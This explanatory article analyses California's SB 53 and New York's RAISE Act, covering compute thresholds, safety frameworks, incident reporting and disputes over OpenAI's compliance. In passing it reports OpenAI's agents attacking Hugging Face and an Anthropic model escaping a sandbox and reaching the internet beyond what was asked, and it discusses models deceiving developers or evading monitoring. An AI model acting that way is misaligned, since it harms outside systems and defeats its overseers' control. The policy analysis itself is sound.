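# California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: the frontier AI transparency laws that followed SB 1047

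## What are SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and whom do they cover?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the companies building the AI models that use the most computing power. SB 53's formal title is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and RAISE stands for Responsible AI Safety and Education. Both laws deal with rare but very large harms, such as a biological weapon that someone builds with a model's help or a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own. They require developers to publish a written account of how they handle these dangers and to tell the state when something goes badly wrong, but neither sets a technical safety standard.

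The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety plan, which the statute calls a frontier AI framework. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). They may not prevent employees who manage the risk of such incidents from reporting a serious danger to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or people with authority inside the company, or punish them for doing so. New York's final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains nearly the same duties to publish and report, but the reports go to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS), and the act has no whistleblower chapter.

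The two laws took shape over about eighteen months:

- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, an earlier bill with broader rules, as Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, recount.
- June 2025: New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- 19 December 2025: New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act after negotiating changes with lawmakers.
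- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs the chapter amendment, a follow-up law that replaces the text of December. The law firm Wiley Rein sets out New York's dates in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).
- 1 January 2027: the RAISE Act takes effect.

### Compute, revenue and the two tiers of developer

Whether either law applies depends first on how many additions and multiplications were used to train a model. Each one is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, compares the total to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. Both states set the threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach it, and 10,000 such chips at full speed would need about 116 days. FLOP here measures a quantity,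 not a speed, but even official papers sometimes confuse the two. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, states SB 53's threshold correctly but gives that of the vetoed SB 1047 in operations "per second".

The threshold applies only to foundation models, which are AI models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A program that only plays chess is outside the laws, however much computing power went into it. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations. That count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs) or other material modifications. A company therefore can't stay under the threshold by splitting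 the work into stages.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or has started a training run intended to exceed the compute threshold. The law can therefore cover a company before its first frontier model exists. A frontier developer is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. California's bill had set this figure at $100 million until lawmakers raised it in response to opposition.

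Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model, with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also publish the safety framework, add summaries of their risk assessments to the transparency report, and send the state periodic summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The civil penalty clauses in both statutes mention only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that skips its transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under those clauses.

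Suppose a company uses 6 × 10^25 operations for a model's base training run and another 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Neither stage alone exceeds the 10^26 threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 does, so the result is a frontier model. The company has the lighter duties if its revenue last year was $300 million, and all the duties if it was $600 million. A company that trains its model with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside both laws, regardless of its revenue or the model's capabilities.

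The revenue test can produce odd results. It includes affiliates' revenue, so the $300 million company would have the full duties if a parent with billions in sales controlled it. It also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company that first passes $500 million during 2026 moves up a tier on 1 January 2027. Money from investors isn't revenue, so a laboratory could raise billions, train the most powerful model in the world and stay in the lower tier until it had enough paying customers.

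The compute test is unclear when one company builds on another's model. Lawfare gives the example of Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If the compute used to train the original model counts toward the total of whoever fine-tunes it, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by adapting Qwen for customer service. If it doesn't count, application companies such as Cursor and Harvey could fine-tune openly released models and offer near-frontier capabilities with little oversight.

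The statutory text gives some support to each reading. The definition of a frontier model includes "the original training run" without specifying who ran it. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which fits better with counting only a company's own work. That second phrase probably excludes Airbnb, but the text is not clear enough to be certain. Lawfare's preferred fix is to count cumulative compute for the model while restricting "frontier developer" to a narrower group of companies.

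### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm has to arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model has to be doing at least one of the following:

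1. giving expert-level help in the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, where the conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
3. evading the control of its developer or user.

These clauses treat human misuse unevenly. A weapons risk counts even if a person directs the model at every step. But a cyberattack, such as shutting down a power grid, falls outside the clause on autonomous crime if a hacker meaningfully supervises the model, however large the damage. The single-incident rule could also exclude some large losses. If a model defrauds a hundred thousand people of $10,000 each, the losses total $1 billion, but a developer could argue that each fraud is a separate incident.

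Both statutes exclude several things from the definition. Information doesn't count if it is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so it isn't enough that another chatbot gives the same answer. Lawful activity of the federal government doesn't count either, nor does harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A separate section of each act excludes loss in the value of equity. Without that exclusion, a fall in share prices could pass the $1 billion mark, because both acts define property to include intangible property.

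New York copied this definition almost word for word, including the exclusions. Wiley Rein's summary suggests a difference because its clause on evading control requires that the evasion show "materially increased catastrophic risk". In the enacted text, those words appear in the definition of a critical safety incident, where they qualify a model's deception of its developer.

California's law also has a more consequential variation within it. The whistleblower chapter repeats the definition but refers to foundation models where the rest of the act refers to frontier models. An employee of a frontier developer can therefore be protected when reporting a catastrophic danger from a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even though the company has no duty to publish anything about that model.

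### Which companies the laws cover in late 2026

Neither statute names a company. Transparency reports don't have to include the amount of compute used to train a model, so outsiders have to estimate it. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins reported estimates that only a few models exceeded the laws' compute threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major laboratories to cross it soon. In May 2026, Sexton still put the number at a handful, compared with at least 30 models above 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The counts he cites, from the research group Epoch AI, date from the first half of 2025, so they probably understate the current numbers.

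In November 2026 New York opened a portal where large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must use it. Google, Meta and xAI are the other likely candidates, since Sexton lists all three among the companies with leading models. Google and Meta have many times the required revenue, so the only open question for those two is whether they meet the compute threshold. The New York office must publish a list of the large developers that file, and once it does, outsiders won't have to rely on estimates alone.

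New York's act applies only to frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A product on the internet easily meets that condition, and the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* points out that coverage doesn't depend on where a company has its headquarters. The act also exempts Empire AI, a research consortium, and it exempts accredited New York colleges and universities to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI. California's statute has no equivalent of these clauses. An ordinary business that buys an AI application has no duties as a developer in either state.

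### The dispute over compute as a threshold

Compute is a proxy for danger, and capable models can fall below the threshold. Singer and Phillips-Robins give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose latest models in October 2025 were below it. Tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US federal body, indicated that those models were far more vulnerable than comparable ones from OpenAI and Anthropic to hijacking (outsiders taking over a model's behaviour) and jailbreaking (outsiders using prompts to get around its safeguards). These results are evidence of weak safeguards more than of catastrophic capability.

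Their stronger argument is that as training methods become more efficient, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, so a model as dangerous as those now trained with more than 10^26 operations may later need fewer than that. The California Legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

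A fixed compute threshold can also become too broad. Sexton cites a projection of 239 models above 10^26 operations by 2030, many of which will be far behind the frontier of their time. He argues for a definition that policymakers can adjust, ideally one based on capability. EU officials can already designate a model below the EU's threshold as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, but neither state's law gives officials that power.

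There is still a good practical case for using compute as the threshold, because a developer can estimate the size of a training run before it starts and so knows in advance whether the law will apply. Capability can be measured only once a model exists, and the result depends on who tests it and how hard they try.

California keeps its compute threshold but reviews it every year. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, the state's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature on whether and how to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider thresholds in federal and international rules, and align with any federal definition as far as the act's purposes allow. It must take input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. It must also weigh how early a company can tell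 that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold is simple and lets companies tell early whether they will be covered, but it is harder for outsiders to verify while companies keep their figures private.

The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited public comments submitted before 1 June 2026. California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no report on file in August 2026, but the report was not due until January 2027.

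This mechanism is weaker than the one in an earlier draft, which let the Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Lawmakers replaced that power with the department's advice, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, so a new threshold requires a new statute. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* prefers SB 53 to its predecessor but says the law's value depends partly on whether California keeps updating its definition of "frontier". The department's mandatory review also leaves out the definition of catastrophic risk, so the department isn't required to consider the gap for human-directed cyberattacks.

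New York has a similar but slower process. From 1 January 2028, the office at DFS must report every year to the governor and legislative leaders and include any changes to the act that it recommends. The two states' thresholds aren't linked, so if California changes its threshold in 2027, New York's stays at 10^26 until its own legislature votes to change it.

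## What must developers publish under SB 53, and what happens if they break their own plan?

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write its own safety plan, called the frontier AI framework, and the state can seek a fine if the company breaks it. The law does not list tests that a model must pass before release. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into public accountability.

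The California Legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that the major developers were already publishing such plans voluntarily, but concluded that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code therefore requires the plan and other documents.

| Document | Who produces it | When | Who can read it |
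|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | In place at all times, with a review at least once a year | Everyone |
| Transparency report: basic facts | All frontier developers | At or before the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Everyone |
| Transparency report: risk summaries | Large frontier developers | At or before the same release | Everyone |
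| Summary of internal-use risk | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Cal OES |

### The ten subjects of a framework

The framework has to describe how the company approaches each of these:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
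3. applying mitigations, meaning safeguards that reduce the risk, based on the results of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the safeguards;
6. revisiting and updating the framework, including what triggers an update and how much a model has to change before it needs a new transparency report;
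7. securing unreleased model weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine a model's outputs) against tampering or theft by insiders or outsiders;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. running the company so that staff actually carry out these processes;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

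In practice, the core of a framework is a set of if-then commitments. A company names a capability that would worry it, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help, and tests each new model for that capability. If a model reaches the threshold, the company applies the safeguards it listed for that level, and managers check the results before release.

SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach, but the company can set its thresholds as high as it likes and choose any safeguards. It could probably satisfy the text on third parties by explaining that it rarely uses them. However, it can face consequences for breaking any specific commitment it writes down, because a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework.

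### Changing the plan

A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute doesn't define "material" or set a standard for the justification. No official has to approve the change, and the new version can be weaker than the old one.

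A developer has 30 days after changing its framework to publish the change, so it can act on a new plan before the public sees it. Suppose a developer has promised that an outside laboratory will test every model at its highest cyber level before release. Releasing such a model without that test would break its framework. But the developer could add the words "where practicable" to the promise on 1 March, release the model without the test on 2 March, and publish the new text with a justification on 31 March. On a plain reading, it would have met both the duty to comply and the deadline, even though the old promise was still on its website on release day.

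Two other duties add to the risk of this manoeuvre. The transparency report is due on release day and must state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, so readers would learn on 2 March that no outside laboratory had tested the model. The law also forbids misleading statements about the framework, and a company that leaves a promise online after abandoning it might be making one. No court has decided how these rules interact.

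### Transparency reports and redactions

The basic transparency report gives the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. It also includes the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the kinds of output the model produces (such as text or images) and any general restrictions on use.

A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments for the model, their results, the extent of third-party involvement and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. It can put all of this in a system card, the technical report that laboratories commonly publish with a new model, so companies that already wrote detailed cards didn't need a new kind of document.

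The framework largely determines what these summaries contain. They must cover assessments "conducted pursuant to" the framework, so a company that hasn't committed to assessing a danger may have nothing to summarise about it. The developer also explains in its framework when a modified model has changed enough to need a report, so a company that regularly updates its models has a good deal of control over how often it reports.

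The duty to report begins when a company makes a model available to third parties for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model doesn't count. An outside laboratory can therefore test a model for months before any report is due, and a company never has to report on a model it keeps internal.

Developers can redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years but don't have to send it to the state, so this requirement matters mainly if an investigator later asks for the full document.

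### Confidential summaries of internal use

Laboratories use their most capable models internally before selling them, and sometimes never sell them. These models can still cause harm, for instance by escaping a test environment or sabotaging the code that staff ask them to write. This is why large frontier developers send Cal OES summaries, every three months by default. A developer that wants a different schedule has to inform the agency in writing.

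These summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and Cal OES has to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. This is reasonable, since a description of how a model might evade its monitoring would interest an attacker. But it leaves only Cal OES to read the summaries, and the act doesn't require the agency to review them, though it must review the critical safety incident reports that developers send. The agency's yearly public-sector report, which starts in 2027, has to cover incidents but doesn't have to cover the summaries. The clause that lets officials pass material to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government covers incident reports and employee reports but not the summaries.

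The Reason Foundation, which broadly supports the law, worries that these filings could become a formality. Companies have to keep sending them even when nothing has changed, and real warnings could be missed among them unless Cal OES analyses and shares what it receives. The flexible schedule makes repetitive filings a little less of a problem, but no one has to analyse the summaries, so they can still go unused however often they arrive.

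### False statements and fines

SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large frontier developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they are implementing or complying with their frameworks. A statement is exempt only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim isn't protected.

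The exception covers only statements. A company that sincerely misreads its own framework, and so breaks it, might have a defence to a charge of misleading the public, but it has no equivalent defence to a charge of failing to comply. A court could still treat the mistake as less severe and set a lower fine.

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty if it:

- fails to publish or send a compliant document;
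- makes a forbidden statement;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. The total would depend heavily on how a court counts violations. If a company skips the same promised safeguard for three models, it might have committed one violation or three, and the statute has no rule for deciding.

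Only the state Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Customers, competitors and advocacy groups that spot a breach can publicise it or complain to his office.

### The first public test: GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The company sorts its models by risk under its Preparedness Framework, and this was its first launch treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but applied the classification as a precaution because it couldn't rule out the possibility.

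Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The framework requires models with high cyber risk to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour the developer doesn't intend, such as acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding capabilities. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had triggered this requirement by classifying the model as High risk and didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place before release.

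OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. OpenAI had tested the model and found no long-range autonomy, so it believed the extra safeguards weren't required. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was confident it complied with SB 53.

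Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release.

If the Midas Project's reading is right, the High classification required the safeguards, and their absence was a breach. Under OpenAI's reading, the outcome depends on whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company based its answer on proxy evaluations, which measure autonomy indirectly, and on the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

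OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had a dangerous cybersecurity capability, so it assumed that it did. It also lacked a decisive test for autonomy, but there it treated the lack of a positive result as enough to release the model without the extra safeguards. A framework could legitimately set different standards of proof for different risks, but if OpenAI's didn't, its treatment of autonomy is hard to reconcile with its caution about cyberattacks.

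OpenAI's clarification in the system card may also have triggered a duty to publish. If it narrowed the commitment, it was arguably a material modification, and OpenAI then had to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days, neither of which a sentence in a system card would provide. If the clarification only explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI had nothing new to publish.

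The case also shows a drawback of making voluntary plans binding. OpenAI classified the model as High without proof that it belonged in that category, which is what a cautious company should do. If every precautionary classification brings legal duties, companies have a reason to wait for firmer evidence before making one.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing California's laws on AI transparency and safety, but couldn't comment on a potential investigation or confirm that one existed. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company pick and change its own plan, and requires only that the company follow the plan and be honest about it.

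### OpenAI's second framework

The dispute grew from one document in February to two by September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a new accusation from the Midas Project that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but hadn't done so.

The commitment came from the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian account of the Fortune story, OpenAI assesses each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each model is supposed to receive a tier from one to three in every category, and the tier determines which safeguards OpenAI applies.

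According to the Midas Project, OpenAI published no tiers for any major model it released after adopting this document. The group listed the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It also found no sections in the system cards that matched the four categories.

OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and given Astra the highest cyber rating, "Critical". OpenAI said that framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the Frontier Governance Framework explained how its practices correspond to regulatory requirements.

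This reply leaves open which document OpenAI has to follow under SB 53. In Nolan's account of the February dispute, both sides argued over the Preparedness Framework's wording, and OpenAI didn't contest that it was binding. The May document looks more like one written for regulators. The statute defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk, and the company's label isn't decisive. A court could therefore find that both documents qualify, and OpenAI would then have to follow both.

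The answer affects the September complaint in different ways:

- **If the May document is binding and OpenAI never assigned the tiers**, it failed to carry out its own plan.
- **If the May document is binding and OpenAI assigned the tiers but kept them private**, it has a problem with its transparency reports, which must summarise the results of catastrophic-risk assessments made under the framework. That duty applies whether or not the company promised to publish the tiers.
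- **If only the Preparedness Framework is binding**, the system cards may be enough, since OpenAI published its assessments under that framework there.

The Midas Project disputes the last possibility. It reads the Preparedness Framework as having no separate assessment of loss of control, even though a model evading its developer's control is one of the three ways a model can cause a catastrophe under SB 53. The missing tier for harmful manipulation matters less for the transparency reports, because manipulation on its own isn't part of the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. It could still matter to the duty to comply if OpenAI promised in a binding framework to assess manipulation.

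The September complaint looks stronger than the February one because anyone can check whether the tiers appear in the system cards. It doesn't depend on whether a model was autonomous, which nobody can measure well. Its weak point is the unclear status of the May document, which OpenAI could resolve by saying which document is its framework under SB 53.

If the May document changed OpenAI's binding commitments, the amendment rule required the company to provide a justification with it. If the document only restated what the Preparedness Framework already required, the tiers added nothing, and their absence is harder to call a breach.

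The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported in August that OpenAI was again rewriting its safety rules, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. The deadline for publishing a revised framework is counted from when OpenAI makes the change, not from when it announces that one is coming. Until the change is made, the existing version applies, and nothing in SB 53 suggests that a better plan later excuses a breach of the earlier one. The procedure would be the same if the revision loosened a commitment that OpenAI had found hard to keep.

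### The Attorney General sues on other grounds

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, and his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a subpoena at the start of October. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to comply with its own internal policies. These allegations closely resemble the two central offences in SB 53, but the complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes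 one claim under each.

A breach of SB 53 could still support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices, including those that breach other statutes, as well as unfair and fraudulent ones. SB 53 also preserves remedies that exist under other laws.

The older laws let Bonta seek more than a fine, which is the only penalty in SB 53's enforcement clause. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he calls risky. Under the older laws, he also doesn't have to prove that a particular internal policy was part of the framework SB 53 requires, or that a misleading claim concerned a risk large enough to count as catastrophic.

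The drawback is that each penalty is small. IBTimes UK reports that Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. With two named defendants, he would need to prove 200 violations against each to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single serious violation.

The Next Web, relying on Politico, wrote that the attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. That conclusion is most persuasive for incident reports, which have their own narrow definition. But a developer's framework must also address risk from internal use, including models that get around oversight, so OpenAI could have broken a specific promise about monitoring or containment even if the attack wasn't a reportable incident. Whether it did depends on the wording of its framework and on facts that the lawsuit may bring out.

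OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The company said it had made extensive efforts since the attack to understand and address misaligned behaviour. No court had ruled on Bonta's claims when IBTimes UK reported on the filing.

Private groups are also suing under the Unfair Competition Law. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. They ask for court orders rather than SB 53's penalty, which only the Attorney General can pursue.

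### The dispute over verification

The Midas Project found its evidence by comparing OpenAI's published documents. This is an achievement of the law, which now gives outsiders a binding plan to compare with each system card. But the group couldn't rerun OpenAI's autonomy tests or see which safeguards were operating inside the company.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls the act a good first step but opposes copying it into federal law, partly because it provides no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions, so ARI expects the state to catch only fairly egregious cases.

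ARI's other main objection is that the act sets no minimum standard. A large company could write that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant, and it could drop any later commitment by publishing an update. ARI also objects that a company that discovers a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market has no duty under the act to reduce it. That is true unless the company promised in its framework to act, and the act doesn't require it to make that promise.

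In support, ARI quotes *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which shaped SB 53. Governor Newsom commissioned the report from a group led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Tino Cuéllar, whose guiding principle was "trust but verify". The group warned that transparency alone is insufficient, citing the tobacco industry's record of distorting public understanding, and called independent verification necessary. Lawmakers dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it. ARI points to bills in Illinois and Michigan that included an audit requirement.

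Defenders of the law answer that disclosure has to come first. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. The Reason Foundation similarly argues that the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, and that the reports should produce the evidence lawmakers need to write better rules.

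These are good arguments against writing a technical standard into statute, where it could be obsolete within a year, but they are weaker against audits. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests and applied the safeguards it promised, even if the state doesn't decide what those should be. If anything, audits matter more when a law lets each company write its own rules.

The Reason Foundation, though supportive, expects that if the reports become routine checklists, California's law will expose the limits of transparency requirements and push legislators towards stricter regulation. In August 2026, OpenAI asked the state to toughen SB 53.

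*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), takes a middle position. It defends SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early or leave people exposed if they wait. The law generates evidence in the meantime. But the report recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

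Several contributors to the report moved to organisations with a stake in the subject after finishing their work on it. Cuéllar now works at Anthropic, another member of the writing group works at Cal OES, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

Ziosi and colleagues describe "trust but verify" as an approach that empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. SB 53 does this only weakly. Cal OES reviews incident reports and the Attorney General can investigate and sue, but no agency has to inspect a developer, test its models or check whether its staff follow its framework. In his complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with only a little public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

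So ARI and the Carnegie group disagree less than they first appear to, since both think the state needs better ways to check on developers. ARI wants a federal law to include third-party verification and minimum standards from the start, while the Carnegie group sees SB 53 as a critical first step and would build the capacity for verification around it.

The Carnegie group identifies the level of detail in frameworks as one of the early choices, and the statute gives companies a reason to be vague. Precise promises are easier for outsiders to check, but they are also easier for the company to break. Cal OES has no power to write rules on what a framework must contain, so the main legal pressure against vagueness is the penalty for failing to publish a "compliant document". To obtain that penalty, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that a framework was too empty to describe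 the company's approach to one of the ten subjects.

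## Which incidents must be reported, and would those of 2026 count?

A large frontier developer writes its own safety plan, but the law decides which events it has to report. Both states require reports only of critical safety incidents, and the definition is narrower than the name suggests. SB 53 lists four kinds:

| Kind of incident | What has to happen | Harm or risk required |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Someone accesses, alters or removes a frontier model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury |
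| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materialises | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this | No actual harm, but the way the model does it must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

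The injury condition leaves a large gap in the clause on weight theft. If foreign hackers copied the weights of a company's best model but nobody died or was injured, the company would have nothing to report under this clause, however dangerous the model. A duty could arise months later if someone used the copy to hurt a person and the company found out. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a wider version of the clause, which also covers thefts that cause only property damage.

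A loss-of-control incident must be reported if it injures even one person. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said loss of control would have to be reasonably foreseeable to lead to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Those figures come from the definition of catastrophic risk, which the loss-of-control clause doesn't use. Her broader point still holds for most cyberattacks, which fall outside the clause because they rarely injure anyone. For example, the clause would cover an escaped model that disabled hospital equipment if a patient was hurt as a result, but not one that only wiped a company's servers.

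Deception is the only kind of incident that a developer may have to report before anyone suffers harm. The model has to deceive its own developer, so tricking a customer or another company doesn't count. The deception must also show a material increase in risk, but neither statute explains how much extra risk is "material".

The exception for evaluations lets laboratories test for deception without reporting every positive result, but it can be hard to apply when a model does more than the test called for. In April 2026 a researcher asked Mythos, an Anthropic model then at an early stage, to escape from a sealed-off test system and send a message back, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The model did so, then also found a way to reach the wider internet. If Mythos had deceived Anthropic during the requested escape, the exception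 would probably apply. It is less clear that the exception would cover deception during the steps that followed.

New York's final definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), lists the same four kinds of incident in the same words, apart from punctuation and an "or" before the last item. An event that falls outside California's definition therefore falls outside New York's too. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* (2026), which reproduces the text as of 14 November, gives 3 April as the date of the latest update.

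### Deadlines and confidentiality

The two states differ more in their procedures. New York's are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026).

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Cal OES | The AI office at DFS |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that one did |
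| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | The same |
| Incidents involving foundation models below the compute threshold | Encouraged but voluntary | No provision |
| First yearly summary | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |

In both states, a report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to identify victims, explain the cause or say what it has fixed. It may amend the report if it learns more, but this is optional.

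New York's legislators won the 72-hour deadline in negotiations with Governor Hochul. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that her proposal, like California's law, gave companies 15 days and required a report only when an incident had definitely happened.

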